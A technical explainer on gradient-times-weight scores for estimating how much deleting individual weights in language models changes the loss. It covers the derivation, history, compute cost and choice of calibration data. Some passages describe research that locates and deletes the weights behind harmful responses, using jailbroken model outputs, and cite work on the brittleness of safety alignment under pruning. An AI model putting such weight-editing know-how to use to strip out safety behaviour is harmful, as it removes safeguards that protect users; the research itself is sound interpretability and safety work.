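# Gradient-times-weight estimates of parameter importance in large language models, and how well they predict the effect of deleting a weight

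## What the estimate is and where it came from

Gradient-times-weight scoring estimates how much each weight in a neural network matters to the network's output. A large language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Even a small model such as Meta's LLaMA3.2-3B has about three billion of them. The simplest definition of a weight's importance is how much worse the model predicts when that weight is set to zero and all the others are left alone. Measuring this separately for billions of weights would take too much computation, so researchers multiply each weight by its gradient, which one round of the standard training calculation provides for every weight at once. The product approximates the effect of deleting the weight. Other names for this estimate include SNIP score, first-order Taylor score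 and weight-adjusted gradient.

### Loss, gradient and ablation

A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a reference text, usually averaged over the tokens, so a lower loss is better. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.9 contributes 0.11.

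The gradient g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the i-th weight, w_i. If g_i is 0.52, raising w_i by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.00052. Backpropagation, which is central to neural network training, computes all of these slopes in one forward and one backward pass through the model.

Ablation means setting a weight, or a larger component, to zero or another fixed value and running the model again. The true ablation effect of w_i is the loss after zeroing w_i minus the loss before, with all other weights unchanged. If the effect is positive, the model predicts the text worse without the weight.

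This measurement is feasible for a modest number of weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) made it on samples of weights from four small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They ran each model on the same texts with and without a given weight and subtracted the two losses. The effects ranged in size from above 0.001 to below 0.000001, where they are too small to distinguish from numerical noise. In a model for Python code, deleting one weight that mattered mainly at the words "import" and "from" changed the loss by 0.00042, compared with a loss of about 2.34 on such code. Deleting an example weight in Pythia-70m, a small conventional language model, changed the loss by 0.000033. Most single weights do very little, so an estimate of their importance has to distinguish between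 very small effects.

### Deriving the estimate

The derivation uses a Taylor expansion, which reconstructs a smooth function near a point from its value, slope and curvature at that point. Hold every weight except w_i fixed, so that the loss L depends on one number, and move that number by some amount d:

L(w_i + d) = L(w_i) + g_i d + ½ h_i d² + higher-order terms

Here h_i is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes as w_i moves. Deleting the weight means moving it all the way to zero, so d = −w_i:

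L(0) = L(w_i) − w_i g_i + ½ h_i w_i² + higher-order terms

Subtracting L(w_i) from both sides leaves the true ablation effect on the left:

L(0) − L(w_i) = −w_i g_i + ½ h_i w_i² + higher-order terms

The first-order estimate keeps only the linear term, −w_i g_i. To rank weights, researchers usually take its absolute value, |w_i g_i|, as the importance score. They reason that a weight has a large influence on the model if removing it would greatly raise or lower the loss.

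Published definitions differ in how they treat the sign. In this report, the signed score is w_i g_i, and the first-order estimate is −w_i g_i, the predicted change in loss when the weight is set to zero. A negative signed score therefore predicts that zeroing the weight raises the loss, which means the weight supports the text in question. For example, if w_i is positive and g_i is negative, the loss falls as the weight grows, so reducing the weight to zero should raise the loss. A positive signed score predicts that zeroing the weight lowers the loss.

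A toy model with one weight, w = 0.02, and loss ½(w + 0.5)² illustrates the estimate. The gradient is w + 0.5 = 0.52, so the signed score is 0.02 × 0.52 = 0.0104, and the estimated change in loss from deleting the weight is −0.0104. Deleting the weight actually lowers the loss from ½ × 0.52² = 0.1352 to ½ × 0.5² = 0.1250, a change of −0.0102. The estimate is off by 0.0002, or about 2 percent, and the curvature term accounts for all of the error. The error is small because the gradient barely changes, from 0.52 to 0.50, as the weight goes to zero.

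*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) proves that w_i g_i also equals the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size, so it measures how the loss responds to a small proportional change in the weight. Shrinking the toy weight by 1 percent lowers the loss by about 0.000104. Deleting the weight shrinks it by 100 percent, and the estimate multiplies the response to a 1 percent shrinkage by a hundred. For one weight and one fixed text, any error in the estimate comes from that extrapolation.

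### From gates on units to single weights

The idea dates back to at least 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to know which units (artificial neurons) a small network could do without. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, which has the same sign as the true ablation effect. Measuring this took a full pass through the training examples for every unit. So they imagined a gate on each unit, a multiplier equal to 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is absent. They approximated the unit's relevance by taking the slope of the error with respect to the gate, at 1, and flipping its sign. The gates always stay at 1, and the paper calls them "just a bit of notational convenience". Mozer and Smolensky wanted both to trim networks and to understand them, by cutting a network down until a simple rule described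 its behavior. They also said the procedure would work on single connections if each one had its own gate.

If a gate c multiplies a single weight w_i, then by the chain rule the slope of the loss with respect to c, at c = 1, is w_i g_i, which is exactly the signed score. A gate on a whole neuron gives a sum of such products. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) write out this sum for a gate placed just after a neuron, where it runs over the neuron's own weights. In the 1988 formula, the gate scales a unit's outgoing signal, so the sum runs over the unit's outgoing connections.

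A year after *Skeletonization*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla moved from units to individual weights in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They worked on a network of about 2,600 weights that read handwritten digits, and they wanted smaller networks that would generalize better from limited data. They defined a weight's "saliency" as the change in the training objective when that weight is deleted, and expanded this change in the same Taylor series. They dropped the linear term, on the grounds that the slope is close to zero once training has converged, and scored weights by the curvature term. *Optimal Brain Damage* is therefore a precursor of gradient-times-weight scoring but not an example of it, although later papers often cite the two together.

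Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues reintroduced the linear term in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). They were shrinking image classifiers to make them run faster, and they scored feature maps, the grids of activations that each filter produces. Their score multiplies an activation, rather than a weight, by its gradient. They granted that the signed product averages out to nearly zero in a trained network, but argued that its absolute value still carries information. They also introduced the term "oracle" for the ranking produced by ablating each component in turn, and this ranking became the standard for judging scores that take less computation. The 2019 paper from the same group applied the method to weights and filters, using the square of the product instead of its absolute value.

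Many language-model papers call the weight-level score SNIP, after the paper *SNIP* by Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018). They put a gate on every connection of an image network and computed all the gate slopes in one forward-backward pass, using a single batch of 100 or 128 images in the smaller experiments. They then kept the connections with the largest absolute slopes. Unusually, they did this before training, so that they could prune once, at random initial weights, and train only the remaining connections. They define the effect of a connection as the loss with it minus the loss without it, which is the reverse of the convention here, but their final score uses the absolute value, so the sign doesn't affect it. The appendix of *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows that this gate-based score equals the absolute value of gradient times weight.

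Researchers studying language models took the score from this line of work. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) used it to compress models of six to thirteen billion weights. It scored groups of coupled weights, which have to be removed together because removing only some would leave the others without an input or an output, and it computed the gradients from ten short texts. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the SNIP score to link a particular behavior of a language model to particular weights.

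### Why weight size or gradient alone will not do

Two simpler alternatives to the product are the size of the weight and the size of its gradient, each of which leaves out one of the two factors. A weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.00001 has an importance score of 0.00002. A weight of 0.00001 with a gradient of 2 has the same score, because removing such a small weight barely changes the loss even when the slope is steep. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.1 is moderate on both measures but scores 0.01, five hundred times as much.

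Mozer and Smolensky had already shown in a small example that weight size can be a misleading measure of importance. They trained a network with four inputs, of which only the first was necessary, while two others were partly correlated with the right answer. The connection strengths were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, so the two redundant inputs looked fairly important. Actually removing each input gave a relevance of 5.36 for the first and almost nothing for the rest. The gate approximation also picked out the first input, but it gave a relevance of only 0.46, less than a tenth of the measured value, and at most 0.03 in magnitude for the others.

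The gap can be far larger in a language model. Ma and colleagues removed 20 percent of LLaMA-7B and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on a standard set of Wikipedia text. The intact model's perplexity was 12.6. Without retraining, it rose to 582 when they removed the groups with the smallest weights, to 27.5 when they removed groups at random, and to 19.1 when they used the best of their gradient-based scores. Choosing by weight size was therefore much worse than choosing at random, at least for whole groups in this model.

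The same point holds for the weights that matter most. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing a handful of already known "super weights" in the OLMo-1B model multiplied its perplexity by 3,663. It also reports that in five other models, zeroing candidate super weights identified by size alone had no measurable effect.

Datta and colleagues compared three ways of choosing important weights in three language models: by size, by gradient, and by the product of the two. In LLaMA3.2-3B, masking about 1,500 weights with extreme gradient-times-weight scores, half a millionth of the model, brought performance on most of their benchmarks close to zero. Masking the same number of weights chosen by size or by gradient did far less damage. This is good evidence that the product locates sensitive weights, but weaker evidence that it predicts the effect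 of deleting them, because the model collapsed when they masked either end of the signed ranking, including the end where the estimate predicts that the loss will fall.

*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) treats the gradient alone as a different quantity from ablation, not a noisier estimate of the same one. Its argument concerns whole layers, but it also applies to individual weights. A gradient describes the response to a tiny change in a weight, whereas zeroing the weight changes it by its full magnitude. Multiplying the gradient by the weight accounts for the size of that change, but still assumes that the slope stays constant along the way.

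### What rides on the estimate

How accurate the score has to be depends on its use. In compression, engineers use it to find weights or groups that the model can lose. They can tolerate some errors because they test the pruned model anyway and can repair part of the damage with further training. A short round of training lowered the best LLaMA-7B result above from 19.1 to 17.6. The same is largely true of related engineering uses. For example, Datta and colleagues use the score to decide which groups of weights to store at full precision while rounding the others to four bits, and then use benchmarks to check the choice.

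Identifying which weights support a behavior requires the score's sign as well as its size. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) computed the loss on examples of harmful responses and ranked weights by the signed score, using the same sign convention as here. The most negative scores mark weights whose removal should make those responses less likely. They then dropped from the list any weights with high absolute scores on ordinary tasks, because the size of a weight's influence matters more than its direction for protecting general ability. Deleting the weights still on the list, roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the model, sharply reduced harmful responses and left most other abilities largely intact. Deleting random weights of matching size from the same parts of the model did not reproduce the effect.

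That experiment does delete the weights, but all at once, so it shows only that the set as a whole matters. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the set is necessary for the behavior, not that it is the entire mechanism. The estimate is the only support for saying that each weight in the set matters or that the weights outside it do not. Researchers also use the estimate to compare two behaviors, by counting how many top-scoring weights they share. Orgad and colleagues do this for different kinds of harmful response, and back up the counts by deleting the weights for one kind and testing the model on another. Without such a test, the comparison would depend entirely on how well w_i g_i predicts the effect of setting w_i to zero.

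## Why weights are not ablated one by one, and which Taylor terms are kept

Ablating every weight separately (setting it to zero and running the model again) takes far too much computation. For example, a model with 8 billion weights might be scored on a calibration set (the texts used to compute the loss) of 128 texts with 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in total. A forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight per token, so one pass over these texts takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Ablating all 8 billion weights in turn takes 8 billion passes, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A forward and a backward pass together take about 6 operations per weight per token, so computing every gradient takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Ablation therefore takes more than 2 billion times as many operations as computing the gradients.

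One data-center GPU can realistically sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the scores would take about half a minute and the ablations about 2,700 years. Reusing results from the layers below each ablated weight would only cut the ablation time by about half. Ablating a sample of 1,000 weights would take about three hours, so researchers can test the estimate on a sample but still need it to score every weight. In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues already considered direct deletion too laborious for their network of about 2,600 weights.

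### How one backward pass yields every gradient

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices. A matrix W turns a list of incoming activations x into a list of outputs y, and the weight W_ab multiplies x_b and adds the result to y_a. Changing the weight by a small amount therefore changes y_a by x_b times that amount. By the chain rule, each token's contribution to the weight's gradient is x_b times the slope of the loss with respect to y_a. If x_b is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the token contributes −0.1.

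The forward pass computes all the activations. The backward pass starts at the loss and works down through the layers, using the gradient at each layer's output to compute the gradient at the output of the layer below. This step uses each weight once per token, as the forward pass does. Computing the gradients of the weights themselves takes a similar amount of work, so the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

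Memory is often a tighter limit than computation. At 16 bits per number, 8 billion weights occupy 16 gigabytes and their gradients another 16. The activations must also stay in memory until the backward pass reaches their layer. *ECoFLaP* (Sung, Yoon and Bansal, 2023) reports that computing gradients for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model takes more than 40 gigabytes, even at 16 bits and with one text at a time. Weights and gradients account for about 27 of those. Engineers can reduce the rest by processing one text at a time and adding up the gradients, or by storing only some activations and recomputing the others, which requires roughly one extra forward pass.

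Sixteen-bit numbers save memory but add rounding error. In *MoreauPruner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect by running the pruning method of Ma and colleagues on the same model in two 16-bit formats. After 20 percent pruning, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 95.8 in one format and 96.6 in the other, and on a second test set it was 202.9 and 210.1. These differences are below 4 percent, although Wang and colleagues warn of "drastically different outcomes". The lists of deleted weights may differ more than the perplexities.

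### What it would cost to keep the curvature term

The Taylor expansion of the ablation effect also contains the curvature term, ½ h_i w_i². Researchers who score language models usually leave it out because it takes too much computation. *Pruning Large Language Models via Accuracy Predictor* (Ji, Cao and Liu, 2023) gives this reason explicitly. The full Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. It had about 6.5 million entries for the digit-reading network of Le Cun and colleagues. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, or 128 million terabytes at two bytes each.

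This argument is weaker than it looks, because the expansion for deleting a single weight needs only h_i, that weight's entry on the Hessian's diagonal, and the diagonal has just one entry per weight. The other entries describe how deleting one weight changes the effect of deleting another. In practice, it is hard to compute the diagonal accurately with a reasonable amount of computation.

Le Cun and colleagues passed second derivatives down from layer to layer, much as backpropagation does with first derivatives, using about as much computation as a gradient. In a deep network this recursion is itself approximate, because it ignores interactions between units in the same layer, and it requires special code. In tests on image networks in 2016, Molchanov and colleagues' implementation of the curvature score was 30 times slower than their first-order score, although they thought a better implementation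 might be only 50 percent slower.

Besides assuming that training had converged, Le Cun and colleagues assumed that the effects of separate deletions add up, which removes the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, and that the loss is nearly quadratic, which removes the higher-order terms. The additivity assumption makes no difference when only one weight is deleted. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, disputes the diagonal assumption and uses the inverse of the whole Hessian. Its score, w_i² / (2[H⁻¹]_ii), estimates how far the loss rises after the remaining weights have shifted to compensate, whereas the true ablation effect is the change in loss when the remaining weights stay fixed.

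Squared gradients approximate the Hessian's diagonal with less computation than calculating it directly. If the loss is a negative log-probability and the model's probabilities match the real distribution of the text, the average curvature for a weight equals the average of its squared gradient. This average is called the empirical Fisher information when it is computed on the actual next tokens. A language model's probabilities match the real distribution only approximately. The equality also applies to gradients of single predictions. When the loss is averaged over a 2,048-token text before its gradient is squared, the tokens' gradients partly cancel. If those gradients are independent, the result understates the curvature by a factor of about 2,048.

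With this substitution, the curvature term becomes half the average of (w_i g_i)², which uses only the products already in the first-order score. Adding it to the linear term rarely matters. If w_i g_i is 0.00001, half its square is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 200,000 times smaller. The squared term can still give a useful ranking on its own. In the LLaMA-7B test of Ma and colleagues, it gave a perplexity of 19.8, close to the linear term's 19.1. After retraining, its perplexity was 17.4, slightly better than the linear term's.

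Harder, Becking and colleagues (2026), in *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)*, found no difference between gradient times weight and squared gradients. They compressed LLaMA-7B to 60 percent of its parameters by replacing each matrix with a product of smaller ones, and used a score to decide which entries to reproduce most closely. Perplexity was 11.27 with either score, compared with 14.02 with weight size and 13.80 when all entries were treated equally. The score only guides an approximation here, so the tie is only weak evidence of how well either version predicts the effect of deleting a single weight.

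More elaborate substitutes recover some of the interactions between weights. In *The LLM Surgeon*, van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues treat the layers as independent and describe each layer by two small matrices, one built from its incoming activations and one from the slopes at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes about 34 million numbers instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁴, but it also assumes that activations and slopes vary independently. In *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider the Fisher substitute too inaccurate and compute the second-order terms directly, testing their method on image models. Their term for each weight adds up its interactions with all the other weights, so it too measures more than the effect of deleting that weight alone.

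### Does the gradient vanish in a trained model?

Some later pruning methods follow Le Cun and colleagues in discarding the linear term, on the assumption that a trained network is at a minimum of its loss. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *D²Prune* for models such as LLaMA-2 and Qwen3, but their method does not need the assumption. They expand the squared difference between a layer's output before and after pruning. This error is zero, its minimum, when nothing has been pruned, so its gradient with respect to the weights is also zero at that point, even for an untrained network. This does not show that the gradient of the language-modeling loss is zero. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues do apply the assumption to the language-modeling loss. They concede that the linear term may not vanish in practice, and offer optional correction steps between rounds of pruning.

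Ma and colleagues keep the linear term because their calibration texts do not come from the model's training data, so the gradient on them need not be zero. Wang and colleagues repeat this argument. In *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that LLaMA-2 is at a minimum on general text and use a curvature score there, but they keep the gradient on medical and legal text, where they say the model has not converged.

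There are good reasons to doubt that a model is at a minimum of the loss, even on its training data. Developers usually stop training when the planned number of tokens runs out, whatever the gradient is. Many released models are then trained further on other objectives, such as human preferences, and there is no reason to expect those models to be at a minimum of the next-token loss on ordinary text.

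Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also keeps the gradient away from zero. In plain gradient descent with decay strength λ, a weight stops moving when g_i = −λ w_i. Its signed score is then −λ w_i², so ranking by score would be the same as ranking by weight size. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each gradient, which breaks this exact relation, but decay still matters. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a documented training run, reports that the query and key matrices, which control how tokens attend to one another, stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens. At that point weight decay began to dominate the gradient's contribution.

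Measured gradients do not shrink to zero either. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a 120-million-weight model on 200 billion tokens and saw the gradient's overall size more than double toward the end. Defazio attributes this to the combination of weight decay λ, normalization layers and a falling learning rate γ. In the simplest case, the ratio of gradient size to weight size settles near √(2λ/γ), which rises as γ approaches zero. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports a large late rise with strong weight decay, and lower final gradients with a schedule that holds the learning rate constant until the last fifth of training. The gradient in a released model therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

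These measurements do not settle the dispute, because they come from single batches of text. Defazio notes that noise dominates such gradients, and a gradient can be large on each batch yet average to zero over all the training data. For the same reason, the gradient on a calibration set of 10 or 128 texts will almost never be zero, even if the texts come from the training data and the model is at an exact minimum over that data. Ma and colleagues are right that the linear term remains, but this does not require a change of data. It is harder to tell whether the term reflects a consistent slope or only the choice of texts. Computing signed scores on two separate halves of the calibration set helps to distinguish these cases, since a consistent slope gives similar scores on both.

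### What the score would measure at a minimum

If the average gradient is zero, the average signed score approaches zero as the number of texts grows, and its sign is due only to sampling. Deleting the weight still changes the loss by about ½ h_i w_i², which is positive at a minimum of the loss. The first-order estimate would therefore wrongly predict that no single deletion matters.

Molchanov and colleagues defended the absolute score against this objection. The products for individual examples still vary around zero, and if they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. This holds only if the absolute value of each product is taken before averaging. The score then measures how strongly the slope varies from one example to the next.

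That variation is closely related to curvature. When the average gradient is zero, σ² is w_i² times the average squared gradient. By the Fisher argument, the average squared gradient equals h_i, so σ² equals h_i w_i², which is twice the curvature term. To the extent that this argument holds, and if the products have a similarly shaped distribution for every weight, absolute scores computed for single predictions would rank weights in the same order as *Optimal Brain Damage*.

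The sizes would still be wrong. For example, a weight of 0.1 might have a gradient of 0.3 on half of the predictions and −0.3 on the other half. The products of gradient and weight are then 0.03 and −0.03, which average to zero, while their absolute values average to 0.03. The average squared gradient is 0.09, which gives a predicted ablation effect of ½ × 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.00045, so the absolute score is about 67 times as large as the predicted effect.

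An absolute score could therefore still be used for pruning, which requires only a ranking of the weights, but not to predict the change in loss. Signed scores would be useless. This problem matters less for studies of particular behaviors, such as the work by Orgad and colleagues on harmful responses. Safety training makes such responses less likely, so a model is unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss on them.

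### Estimating gradients from forward passes alone

Some researchers estimate gradients from forward passes to avoid the extra memory that backpropagation needs. They draw a random number z_i for every weight, add a small multiple ε of these numbers to the weights, and measure the loss. Then they subtract the same amounts from the original weights and measure the loss again. Dividing the difference between the losses by 2ε gives the slope along that random direction, and multiplying the slope by z_i gives an estimate of g_i. The estimate is correct on average because the contributions of the other weights cancel over many draws. A program can regenerate the random numbers from a short seed instead of storing them, so the procedure needs little more memory than running the model.

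The disadvantage is that the estimates are noisy. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (Li and Bhaskara, 2025) gives the variance after n draws as (g_i² + Σ_j g_j²)/n, where g_i is the gradient for weight i and the sum runs over all weights. Every weight in the model therefore adds noise to each weight's estimate. For a weight with a typical gradient in a model with 8 billion weights, the noise in a single draw is about 89,000 times the gradient itself. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient takes about 8 billion draws with two forward passes each, twice as many passes as ablating every weight directly. A weight with a gradient a thousand times the typical size would need about 8,000 draws to reduce the noise to the size of its own gradient.

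*Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) measures this problem by the cosine between the estimated and exact gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For d weights, a single draw gives a cosine of about √(2/(πd)), regardless of the model or text. That is 0.00004 for the 355-million-weight model in the paper's experiments and 0.000009 for 8 billion weights. For scoring single weights, it is better to find the memory for a backward pass.

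Forward-only estimates are more useful for larger components. Sung and colleagues used one number per layer to decide how much of it to prune, and another method to choose which weights to remove. They tested this on BLIP-2, an image-and-text model. Memory use fell from 22.4 to 8.93 gigabytes, and the pruned model's average benchmark score was 58.0, against 58.2 with exact gradients. One random draw per example was enough, since taking more draws on fewer examples, with the same number of forward passes, did not improve the result.

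Li and Bhaskara scored whole neurons in Llama models to choose which neurons to fine-tune. They averaged 2,048 estimates, which takes 4,096 forward passes, and still expected to misidentify more than 20 percent of the top tenth of neurons. Selecting neurons this way nevertheless improved the fine-tuned models.

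## Choosing the texts and the loss used for scoring

Researchers always compute gradients for a particular loss on particular texts, so a weight's importance score depends on both. In the Python model of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for example, the weight that mattered mainly at the words "import" and "from" would probably score close to zero on code that contained neither word.

*NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the weight by the slope of a function I, which can be the loss or any other quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. The Taylor argument is the same for every choice of I, but the kind of importance the score measures depends on I and on the texts.

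### General text or examples of one behavior

People compressing a model usually score its weights on a broad sample of ordinary text, because they want to keep everything the model can do. Many use 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. To find the weights behind one behavior, researchers compute the scores on examples of that behavior. Orgad and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and paired each one with a harmful response.

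The list of top-scoring weights changes with the texts. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues compared lists layer by layer using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The lists for malware and for physical harm overlapped substantially. A list for a harmful category and one for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, shared almost no weights. Part of that gap may come from the method, which excludes weights that matter for general tasks, since unrelated behaviors are most likely to share those weights.

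Writing examples of a behavior also takes abilities unrelated to that behavior. A weight that helps the model spell English words will tend to have a negative signed score on harmful responses in English, although it has nothing to do with harm. Scoring the weights on a second dataset helps to filter out such weights.

### Reference answers or the model's own

Examples of a behavior usually consist of a prompt and an answer, which is either the model's own or a reference answer written by a person or another model. A reference answer may contain phrasing that the model would almost never produce, so some high-scoring weights may concern style. The model's own answers avoid this problem but have a less obvious drawback for gradient scores.

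If the model samples each token from its own probabilities, the slope of −log p(y) averages to zero over the possible tokens. The slope for a token y is minus the slope of p(y), divided by p(y). Weighting each token by p(y) cancels the division, so the average is minus the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

For example, suppose token A has a probability of 0.8 and token B has 0.2, and raising a weight increases A's probability at a rate of 0.1. B's probability then falls at the same rate. The slope of the loss is −0.1/0.8 = −0.125 when A comes next and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 when B does. The average is 0.8 × (−0.125) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.

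Signed scores on such samples therefore approach zero as more samples are added, regardless of what the weight does. Absolute scores for single predictions still differ between weights, as they do at a minimum of the loss.

The harmful responses used by Orgad and colleagues avoid this problem because they came from a jailbroken version of each model, and the original model would seldom produce them. For some other harm-related abilities, Orgad and colleagues used the model's own responses. The signed scores are then informative only if those responses differ from ordinary samples, for instance because the model always generated the most likely token.

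A model's own answers can still be useful for pruning. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) compares three kinds of calibration text for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Mathematical reasoning text preserved more mathematical ability than pre-training text did, but the score on a broader science test was 2.2 percent lower. The model's own reasoning text worked best overall. When the researchers removed the thinking from the model's responses, performance dropped to the level achieved with the mathematical text.

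### Loss on every token or only on the response

Ordinary text has no prompt, so every token counts toward the loss. For prompts with responses, Orgad and colleagues use only the response:

L(x) = −log p(response | prompt)

The loss does not include how well the model predicts the prompt, though the prompt's activations still affect the gradient. Excluding the prompt's loss can determine whether a weight is included in the list. Suppose a prompt has 30 tokens and the response has 90, and a weight's signed score averages −0.00004 on response tokens and 0.00012 on prompt tokens. The score over the response alone is negative, so the weight supports the response. Averaged over all 120 tokens, the score is exactly zero, because the weight makes the prompt harder to predict by the same total amount that it makes the response easier to predict.

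Researchers can narrow the loss further, for example to the first few words of a response or to one kind of token. The scores then measure something more specific, but they are noisier because they average over fewer predictions.

### How many texts, and how long

Published gradient scores are computed from very different amounts of text. Ma and colleagues used ten short texts. Ai and colleagues used 32 passages of 128 tokens from BookCorpus, or 4,096 tokens in total. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *High-Fidelity Pruning for Large Language Models*, used 43,128 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4. This comes to about 44 million tokens, more than ten thousand times as many as Ai and colleagues used.

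The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent texts, so going from 32 texts to 128 halves it. Tokens from the same passage share a topic and style, so for a fixed number of tokens, many short passages usually give a steadier average than a few long ones. Long passages matter mainly for weights that help the model use distant context.

Ai and colleagues found that the quality of their pruned models depended heavily on which texts they drew, and that neither the number nor the length of the texts was the dominant factor. They sampled many candidate sets of texts, pruned the original model once with each, and compared the results on 128 fixed texts. They kept the set whose pruned model gave probabilities closest to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. Searching 50 candidates took less than ten minutes on one GPU.

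With half of Llama3.1-8B removed, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 48.9 with the selected set and 72.3 without selection. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, it was 70.1 with the selected set and 115.6 without. These results come from gradient-based scores and suggest that 32 short passages are too few for such scores to be stable. Ai and colleagues add up thousands of absolute scores to rate each neuron or attention head, which should average out some of the noise, so scores for single weights from the same texts are probably even less stable.

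### Using two datasets to isolate a behavior

To drop weights that matter for general ability, Orgad and colleagues score a second dataset. They use Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, from which they removed prompts related to safety. The formula is a set difference:

S(p, q) = S_target(q) − S_general(p)

S_target(q) contains the fraction q of weights with the most negative signed scores on the target behavior. S_general(p) contains the fraction p of weights with the highest absolute scores on general tasks. The minus sign removes any weight in S_general(p) from S_target(q).

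The following example has ten weights, with scores in units of 0.00001.

| Weight | Signed score, target behavior | Absolute score, general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 8 |
| 2 | −7 | 1 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 7 |
| 5 | −2 | 4 |
| 6 | −1 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 |

With q = 40 percent, the target list contains weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. With p = 30 percent, the general list contains weights 1, 4 and 6. Subtracting the general list from the target list leaves weights 2 and 3. Weight 1 supports the behavior most strongly, but the subtraction removes it because general tasks also depend on it. Raising p to 70 percent would also remove weight 3.

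The sign of the scores affects which weights are selected. If the target list used absolute scores, it would contain weights 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the final list would be 2, 9 and 10. Two of those three have positive signed scores, so the estimate predicts that deleting them would make the behavior more likely.

The scores don't determine p and q. Orgad and colleagues chose them on separate validation data, looking for the largest drop in harmfulness with the least loss of general ability. In a model with 8 billion weights, their final lists would contain 40,000 to 80,000.

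The subtraction protects only what the general dataset covers. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the listed weights, the models also began to refuse some harmless questions about financial advice. They attribute this to such questions being close to topics that the models had learned to refuse. They had removed safety-related prompts from the general dataset, which left few examples that could have protected such answers.

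### Evidence from activation-based scores

Most research on calibration data concerns pruning methods that do not use the gradient of the loss. Wanda, one of the most common, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the overall size of its incoming activation on the calibration texts. SparseGPT uses the incoming activations to approximate a Hessian for each layer and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Neither method needs correct answers or a choice of which tokens to predict.

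The results are only indirect evidence about gradient scores. Like Wanda's scores, gradient scores depend on the texts through the incoming activations, but they also depend on them through the slopes of the loss. They may well be more sensitive to the texts than Wanda's scores are, but the studies below do not test this.

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, compressed nine models with two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and two quantization methods, which store weights at lower precision. They drew ten sets of 128 passages from each of five sources, which gave 1,800 compressed models, and tested each on 11 tasks. Both pruning methods removed half the weights. Across all fifty sets, average accuracy for a given model varied by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points with Wanda and by 2.4 to 4.8 with SparseGPT.

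Accuracy on single tasks varied more, even between random samples from one source. With ten calibration sets from C4, the accuracy of LLaMA-7B after SparseGPT pruning ranged from 66.4 to 73.0 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Such differences may not show up in perplexity. When Williams and Aletras pruned the chat model Vicuna-7B with ten sets of news articles, its perplexity stayed close to 12.7, while its BoolQ accuracy ranged from 57.0 to 71.6 percent. They recommend that researchers test several calibration sets and publish the texts they used, because a random seed does not guarantee the same sample on other software.

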